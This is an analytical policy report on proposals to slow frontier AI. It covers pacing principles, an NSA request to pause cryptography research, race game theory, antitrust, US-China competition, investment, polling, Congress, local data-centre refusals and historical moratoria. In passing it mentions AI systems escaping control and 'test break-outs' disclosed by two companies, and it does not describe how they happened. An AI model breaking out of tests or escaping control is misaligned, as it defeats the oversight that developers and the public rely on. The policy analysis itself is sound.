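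3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle includes the largest change. Officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. They would have to follow a defined procedure, so that they could not act arbitrarily or in secret. This would be a binding limit, and it would reach further than California's vetoed SB 1047, which set conditions for training but gave officials no power to block it, or New York's first RAISE Act, whose ban covered only deployment.

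For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. This probably slows development only a little. If a company finished such a model every three months, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%, and by less if its researchers kept working with the previous model. The wait might still be worthwhile as a fixed time for testing, because a company can check whether it waited 14 days much more easily than whether it was careful.

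Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Giving up that much of a lead makes the gesture more credible, but it also shows how little time any one company can lose before it falls behind.

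Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm by complying with that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good practice can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a race among companies to match them does not reassure him.

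### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December the US government reportedly made its own request for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic had told officials that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* account.

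The companies replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to them, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

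The administration had dismissed a general slowdown but was apparently willing to ask for a narrow one when it saw a specific threat to national security. Unlike the calls for pacing, its request named two companies and one line of research. Neither company publicly agreed to it, although their leaders had spent the autumn calling for restraint. They may have had good reasons, since defenders need to know about weaknesses to fix them.

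### Why agreement produced no rule

The company heads agreed that AI should advance more slowly, but in their September exchange they did not agree on a speed. A rule would need a measure of progress, a permitted rate and someone to decide when a company had exceeded it. Altman and Musk could endorse pacing briefly because they left all three undecided, and legislators would have to settle them before writing Amodei's fifth principle into law.

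The companies that agreed could not bind the ones that didn't. Amodei himself wrote that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. Only governments can impose a limit on everyone, but the president opposed one, and Republicans in Congress had mostly followed him.

The new Congress may be more active. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to make AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Cohen seems more likely to be right about a law that would let officials block training. A narrower bill on testing or incident reports might attract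 enough Republicans, especially since six companies have accepted outside audits in principle.

### Whether the call was self-serving

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern is real but secondary to commercial ambition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that each of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic because the company already did much of what it wanted governments to require of others.

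Karpf is more specific in criticizing embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. Without that backing, an evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. Evaluators paid far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they are paid as much, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

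Amodei's second essay answers part of this. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asked for legally required evaluators and for officials with the power to stop Anthropic's own training. He also cites revenue and commercial leads that Anthropic has given up, including through the six-week delay. His proposals are real concessions if Congress acts on them, but if it doesn't, Anthropic gives up little beyond the delay. Even with a law, who should pay the evaluators would remain a problem.

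A proposal can also be both sincere and profitable. A general slowdown would restrain Anthropic, but it would also make it harder for a rival to overtake the company. This is a good reason to be wary of the antitrust exemption, which would let the leading companies negotiate the terms among themselves. It is a much weaker reason to reject a statute, because legislators would write the terms and could choose ones Anthropic doesn't want.

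## Competition, money and public opinion in AI

The head of an AI company can sincerely want the industry to slow down and still train the next model as fast as possible, because stopping alone would give up the company's lead without stopping its rivals. Governments are in the same position. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone might be better off stopping together but each does better by carrying on. How hard it is to solve depends on how much companies and governments value winning and how bad they think losing control of AI would be. Investment adds to the pressure to continue. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but their opposition has produced binding limits mainly on where companies can build data centres.

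### When racing pays

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause or to race towards AI far more capable than people. The payoffs below are invented, with the American payoff listed first and winning alone worth 5.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma over whether to race or pause AI development. If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both paused.

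These payoffs leave out the danger that someone loses control of AI. Suppose each country that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of this happening, and that it would lower each country's payoff by C. The American payoffs then change as follows.

| C | Both pause | Only the US races | Only China races | Both race | Best American choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Race |
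| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Race |
| 15 | 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do what China does |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | −3 | −4 | Pause |

When C is below 10, neither country wants to pause even if the other does, so inspections achieve little. Inspections help most when C is between 10 and 20, because each country would pause if it were confident that the other would. Above 20, pausing is better even if China races.

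### A model of national self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) develops this argument more fully. It models a game between two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races to build superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If a country wins by racing, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which does harm C to both countries. A country that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to beat a rival that races. The odds of winning also depend on the capability gap between the two and on how uncertain the route to superintelligence is.

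According to the formulas, pausing is in a country's own interest when C exceeds a threshold. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with the uncertainty parameter at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6 if the rival pauses and 8.9 if it races. So a country that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good (C = 2) should pause if it trusts its rival to pause too, but should not pause alone. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when it is less clear what it takes to win. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers both thresholds.

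The model is a good answer to the claim that a moratorium could never be in a state's interest, but it is weaker as a forecast. Its least realistic assumption is probably that a pause removes all the danger and one of the countries then wins safely. In the model, a mutual pause leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged and makes neither side worse off. A real moratorium would delay the benefits of AI, and the safety research done during it might fail.

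The model also excludes secret cheating and lets each country choose only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor, although a president facing an election may not act like one. They expect adding countries would leave less room for a pause.

Their evidence that leaders increasingly fear losing control is also selective. It includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the Bletchley summit, but omits the order's repeal and the change of mood at the Paris summit. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

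Leaders act on their own estimates of W and C. Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which puts W close to 1, and he dismisses the worst predictions, which puts C close to 0. With those values, the best policy in the model is the one he has chosen.

### Companies and antitrust law

The same logic applies to companies, except that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In most markets, the law should prevent such agreements. Two bakers would both earn more if they agreed to bake less bread, and the law forbids this because their customers would pay higher prices. But the law also hinders agreements to slow down that would make customers safer.

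Even an agreement among some of the companies might not be enough. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in endorsing Amodei's September call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that an agreement on pace could limit what models can do, how companies use their computing power, or how much they put into new systems rather than existing ones.

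OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Some senators had already tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Giving what he called his personal view, he said the regulations would keep new competitors out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

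Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them about it in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and almost none wanted Congress to write one. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition, given the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' society.

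A letter from the administration would probably be enough to let AI companies share test results. It would do less for an agreement on the pace of development, because customers could still sue and the administration, which opposes slowing down, would have to agree to issue it.

### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American models on sale. The true gap is probably larger, because American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In early December 2026 the strongest of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

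Chinese models are much closer to American ones commercially. García Herrero, an economist, tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. American models handled about 70% of that traffic in autumn 2025 and about 30% a year later. Price explains much of this. DeepSeek charges $0.14 for its V4 Flash model to read a million tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. The traffic shares measure popularity among cost-conscious developers, not ability, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

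The American lead over China is widest in hardware. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Those chips would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Chinese companies also use American chips, so their total disadvantage is smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that the safety rules now under discussion would reduce that advantage by 1% or 2%.

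That estimate seems about right for testing and reporting rules, and if so, the race with China is a poor reason to reject them. The estimate doesn't apply to a pause by the United States alone, because a six-month pause could use up most of a lead measured in months.

### Why the side behind may refuse

A mutual pause preserves the competitors' current order. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a country whose lead gives it a 73% chance of winning should accept a pause once C reaches about 0.4, with the other parameters as in the first example. The country behind should hold out until C reaches 2.8, because cutting corners improves its odds more.

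China has further reasons to refuse. García Herrero argues that it is catching up in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a freeze now would limit it just as its advantages grow. Amodei also called for both pacing and tighter controls on chip sales to China, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks this position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

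Some of the resistance to limits comes from views about arms control that predate AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions to the United States hastened the Soviet decline. When an American visitor to Beijing mentioned how long the two superpowers took to start coordinating on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis, his Chinese counterpart expressed a similar view, replying, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

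Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein accept that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), published in October, they argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade until China accepts a mutual slowdown. In the payoff table, the threat lowers China's payoff from racing. When C is 5, China gains 0.5 by racing while the United States pauses, so a trade penalty worth more than 0.5 would make pausing its better choice. If the United States were racing too, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5. The threat therefore works much better if the United States is willing to slow down itself.

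The main objection is that China can do the same to the United States. The Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* treats Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China as partly an acknowledgement of Chinese leverage. That leverage includes licences for critical raw materials and antitrust investigations of American companies. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) likewise attributes looser chip controls to fear of trade disruption. But Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the United States would have the advantage as a trade war escalated.

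Offering chips as a reward may not work either. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, Trump said in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's more powerful H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes trading chips for safety commitments and considers a grand bargain unrealistic. But it thinks the two governments could hold narrow talks on the most extreme risks, which both now take seriously.

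Salib and Goldstein are right that China needs a reason to accept a limit. But a trade threat could easily confirm China's suspicion that the limit is meant to hold it back, and a deal that let China catch up in some way would be more convincing. A deal also needs an American president who wants a slowdown. At their September summit, Trump and Xi extended a trade truce by two months, and neither agreed to slow AI.

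### What stopping would cost

A pause on training would directly cost AI companies less than their total revenue, because they could still sell the models they already have. But they have planned their spending around rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could meet these commitments only if it kept growing quickly, which probably requires better models.

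Many more people now have money at stake. Anthropic's share listing in November, the largest ever, raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. García Herrero reports that the largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lenders want about 1.15 percentage points more interest on AI-linked debt than on government bonds, against 0.78 for comparable corporate debt overall. A long pause in AI development would presumably widen that difference and make it harder to refinance data centres already under construction.

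The wider economy also depends on this investment. AI start-ups received nearly two-thirds of American venture capital in the first half of 2025, according to the data company PitchBook. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software made up only 4% of American GDP in those months but accounted for 92% of its growth. He noted that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have made up some of the difference. Still, a politician who supported a pause would risk being blamed for a recession and could not easily show that the pause had prevented a disaster.

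### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending was soon much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised about $125 million that year. It favours a single national AI standard over separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections.

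Advocates of AI safeguards also have money, though less than their opponents. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour such safeguards.

This spending probably matters most as a warning, because a legislator who sees a super PAC target the sponsor of one state law may hesitate to sponsor another. It explains less about why Congress has passed no limit, since Congress was just as inactive in 2023 and 2024, before most of the money arrived.

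### What the public wants

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% chose "too slow", and about a quarter thought the speed was right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

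Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to stop it or caring enough to vote on the issue. A 2025 Future of Life Institute poll came closer to asking about a prohibition. It also produced a figure of 64%, in this case the share of Americans who did not want superintelligence developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that restriction, but the AP-NORC result makes its figure easier to believe.

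The AP-NORC poll also offers limited support for the argument that the United States must beat China. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

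But neither party had much to gain from this discontent. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A party has little reason to spend time on an issue where voters don't trust it, particularly when its donors are divided.

### Why Congress has not acted

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*). None had become a federal limit on frontier AI by early December. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the stricter bills in September 2025. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, but it would not cap what they could train.

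Much of the effort has gone into a different dispute, over whether federal law should override state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a framework that would write existing federal programmes into law and suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the framework did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Companies mainly want relief from state laws, while supporters of those laws won't give them up for a weak federal one. A bill strong enough to satisfy those supporters therefore tends to lose the companies' support.

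The companies' calls for a slowdown in September made lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not produce a quick route to a law, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but Congress passed none. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed this to a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition.

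Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities will fall far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat because it favours light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could still bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

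### Data centres and local refusals

Local governments have been much more willing to reject data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion, García Herrero reports. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, according to a New York Times/Siena poll, and many blame them for higher electricity bills.

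A town council can impose a binding limit where Congress has not, mainly because a developer needs its permission to build a data centre. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, so a legislature would have to pass a new law to stop one, while a council can stop a data centre by rejecting an application. The project is also impossible to hide, and the people who would live with the noise and power lines vote in local elections, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. A council in Arizona also doesn't have to worry much about China, since its own refusal will hardly affect the national race.

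These refusals are binding limits on building at a particular site. They don't cap computing power, because a company can build in the next county or another country, and the $130 billion includes projects that were only delayed. If enough places refused, total computing power would grow more slowly, which would be a kind of pacing. Most of the objectors, however, are worried about water and electricity, not about losing control of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would prevent companies from moving projects elsewhere in the country.

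A local refusal can be easy for a developer to get around. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center complex, so the project could not use city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that needed far less water and pursued the project on the same land, outside the city limits.

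## What separates the restraints that held from those that lapsed

Most restraints that lasted forbade something few people could profit from. Where a rival stood to gain by cheating, each side needed some way to watch the other. The table compares the cases, with frontier AI in the last row. Ratings such as "low" are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Instrument | Whom it bound | Value forgone | Capable actors | Who controlled a necessary input | Detection | Forbidden act | Duration | Did the activity stop? |
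|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Voluntary pause | Biologists who agreed | Low: a short delay | Few laboratories | Two signatories' laboratories | Hard | Precise | 7 months | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Missile exports (MTCR), 1987 | Export guideline | Member governments | Moderate: lost sales | Few, then more | Members' companies, at first | Tests easy, shipments hard | Precise, but open to reinterpretation | Still in force, loosened | It slowed |
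| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty with inspection | Two governments | Moderate: other missiles remained | Two, then more | Each government | Good until 2001 | Precise | Until 2019 | Yes, until Russia's 9M729 |
| Human cloning, from 1998 | National bans, European protocol | Everyone in those countries | Low | Almost none | Nobody | Hard | Precise | Still in force | It never started |
| Contagious bird flu, 2012 | Voluntary pause | 39 signatories | Low | Few laboratories | Mainly NIH | Hard | Precise | 12 months | Yes, then it resumed |
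| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Funding condition | US grantees | Low | Few, but growing | US funders | Hard | Vague | 3 years | About half of it |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Funding condition | US grantees | Low for companies, disputed for medicine | Growing | US funders | Hard, with some audits | Broad | Since May 2025 | Mostly, where federal money pays |
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | National bans, US budget rider | Everyone in those countries | Small so far | Growing | Clinics and patent holders, in part | Hard | Precise | Still in force | Almost: three known births |
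| Frontier AI, from 2023 | Open letters, company promises, reporting laws | Nobody, by law, as regards training | Very high | A handful, with others months behind | Chip makers | Data centres easy, their use hard | Vague | No limit took hold | No |

### Low value

Nobody was making money from cloned babies or more contagious flu, so forbidding them cost companies almost nothing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three apparent exceptions. One is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. The others are nuclear power, which some countries restrict at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year, and human challenge trials, in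 which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

It is unclear who could have collected these large sums. A cooler planet benefits people who didn't pay for it, and a drug company that sold a Covid vaccine two months sooner would not necessarily have sold more doses. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. The explanation should therefore be narrowed to say that restraint is hard when the people restrained could keep much of the profit. Frontier AI fits that description better than anything else in the table, because a company can charge for a better model as soon as it releases it.

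For weapons, military value plays the same role. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at arms control since ancient times and judges military value to be the most important influence on whether governments want a limit, but not the only one. Poison gas is useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most governments have refrained from using it.

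### A clear line

Bans work best when everyone can tell what they forbid. Scharre and Lamberth contrast "no gas" with early twentieth-century rules that let submarines and aircraft attack only some targets, which broke down in wartime. The line biologists drew in 1974 was similarly clear. The 2014 funding pause, however, depended on what a researcher could "reasonably anticipate", and some of the research it was meant to stop went ahead.

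The INF Treaty ended even though its limits, set at missile ranges of 500 and 5,500 km, were very clear. A rule can also be too precise. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new technology should be based on the technology's intended use, because nobody can predict the technical details.

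AI campaigners have struggled to propose a limit that is both clear and aimed at what people fear. A compute threshold is clear but technical, while a ban on superintelligence addresses the fear but leaves unclear which training runs it would forbid. A clear line probably helps a limit last once governments want one, but there is less reason to think it makes them want one.

### A single funder or regulator

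NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and much of the known work on contagious flu, so it could change what laboratories did by changing the terms of its grants. Heritable human genome editing is the best counterexample, because nearly everyone has avoided it even though no single body funds it.

In the cases that seem to fit, it is also hard to tell whether a powerful funder or low commercial value made the restraint hold. The two usually occur together, because governments tend to be the main funder of work that companies don't expect to profit from. The insulin race of 1977, in which a leading laboratory broke NIH's rules, helps a little to separate them. It is only one incident, but it suggests that the funder's power was weaker than it looked.

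A regulator with the power to refuse permission may be a stronger check. AI Impacts points out that officials are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. By its account, safety oversight has made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. The restraint on nuclear power held even though some of the lost value belonged to identifiable companies. It also varied greatly by country, with France continuing to build plants while Italy banned nuclear power.

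Frontier AI has neither. Investors and customers pay for it, and no developer needs an official's approval to train a model.

### A disaster or a visible violation

He Jiankui's experiment led China to write a criminal ban, and accidents in American laboratories preceded the 2014 funding pause. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. It is hard to know how much such events contribute to restraints, because people who already oppose a technology will cite its worst moment.

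Harm has been neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Scientists agreed to the 1974 pause although no recombinant bacterium had hurt anyone. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The test break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 helped prompt company promises but no limit.

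Disasters seem to make governments consider restraints they would otherwise have ignored, but other factors decide whether they adopt one. Adoption can also take decades. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with other coordination problems, gives two examples. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, governments banned its use in 1925, and they banned the weapons themselves only in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Waiting for an AI disaster to prompt a rule would be a poor strategy if the first one is very large.

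### Agreement between great powers

Governments could ban human reproductive cloning one country at a time. The lack of a worldwide treaty did little harm, because no government feared falling behind the others. Missile limits, by contrast, had to be negotiated between rivals, and Washington and Moscow could agree on complicated rules partly because only two parties had to accept them.

For a restraint to hold, rival powers also had to want it at the same time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the 1946 Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. China's suspicion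 that a pause would freeze the American lead is similar to the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan.

So great-power agreement appears necessary only when one power would gain by going ahead alone. AI meets that condition. Most of the leading developers are in two countries, which helps, but those countries have so far agreed only to talk and to report incidents.

Scharre and Lamberth write that a treaty's legal status has had "little to no bearing" on whether it works, because governments comply mainly out of fear that others will respond in kind. This is persuasive for governments at war, but it applies much less to a company under a national statute, since a court can fine the company or imprison its managers. An American law limiting training could therefore bind American developers well and still do nothing to limit development in China.

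### Verification

The evidence from these cases seems most mixed on whether verification helps restraints last. Cloning bans have lasted without inspectors. The INF Treaty ended even though it once had inspectors at the factory gate, but those inspections had stopped long before the treaty failed, and inspectors could not have made Russia want to keep it.

The cloning bans needed no inspectors because a country that kept its ban lost nothing if another country broke it. When each party's restraint depends on the other's, each has to be able to see what the other is doing, though this doesn't always require inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because battleships are hard to hide.

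*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies to explain why some are harder to check than others. It compares how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of each technology and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because an inspector who visits a common kind of factory learns many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
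|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles from 1970) | Possible with limited inspection (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (drones, cyber weapons) |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles and failed, in large part because neither could reliably tell a missile from a space rocket. By the 1970s both kept their missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from large surface sites with liquid-fuelled rockets. The difference was then visible from orbit, and the two countries went on to agree to limits on missiles.

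AI would probably be hard to restrict by treaty because its military and civilian uses are difficult to separate. The same model can help design a drug or a pathogen, and the same data centre can serve a bank and an army. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because inspectors could count the chips without having to understand the software.

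### Why some moratoria become permanent

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett distinguished moratoria that were soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans. He put the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding, and the FDA's partial halt to genetic screening in 2013 in the first group. In the second he put the moratoria on human cloning and heritable gene editing, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground.

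The division is useful, but cases can move between the two groups. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing failed when the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961, before the treaty replaced it, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Since Barnett wrote, gain-of-function research has moved the other way, from a funding pause that ended to a funding ban with no end date.

Whether a restraint holds or lapses seems to depend on three things: whether anyone with influence wants the work to resume, whether the people who imposed the stop said what would end it, and whether research could meet that condition. Biologists badly wanted to resume recombinant DNA work, while hardly anyone lobbied for cloned babies. Scientists could build better containment and test it, but they have no comparable way to produce the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 gene-editing summit asked for. A ban on research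 makes an end condition harder to meet. AI Impacts describes how opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which nobody can do without experiments.

The last difference is what happens if nobody acts. The biologists had scheduled a conference to review their pause, whereas congressional staff copy the ban on embryo editing into each year's budget unless someone objects. Barnett's own example is Germany, which suspended some nuclear power in 2011 for a planned three months and later abandoned nuclear power altogether.

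Barnett expected an AI pause to become permanent by default because no known method could prove an advanced system safe. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Scher and a different Barnett, Peter, call for a worldwide halt until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophe, and they accept that this could take decades.

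An AI pause would therefore have the same kind of exit condition as an indefinite ban, but it would face the kind of opposition that short bans faced. The opponents would probably win, at least at first. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments would push to end the pause from the first day, whereas nobody did that for cloning. Barnett's fear becomes more plausible if a disaster comes first and turns voters firmly against AI, as happened with nuclear power in Germany.

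### What so few cases can support

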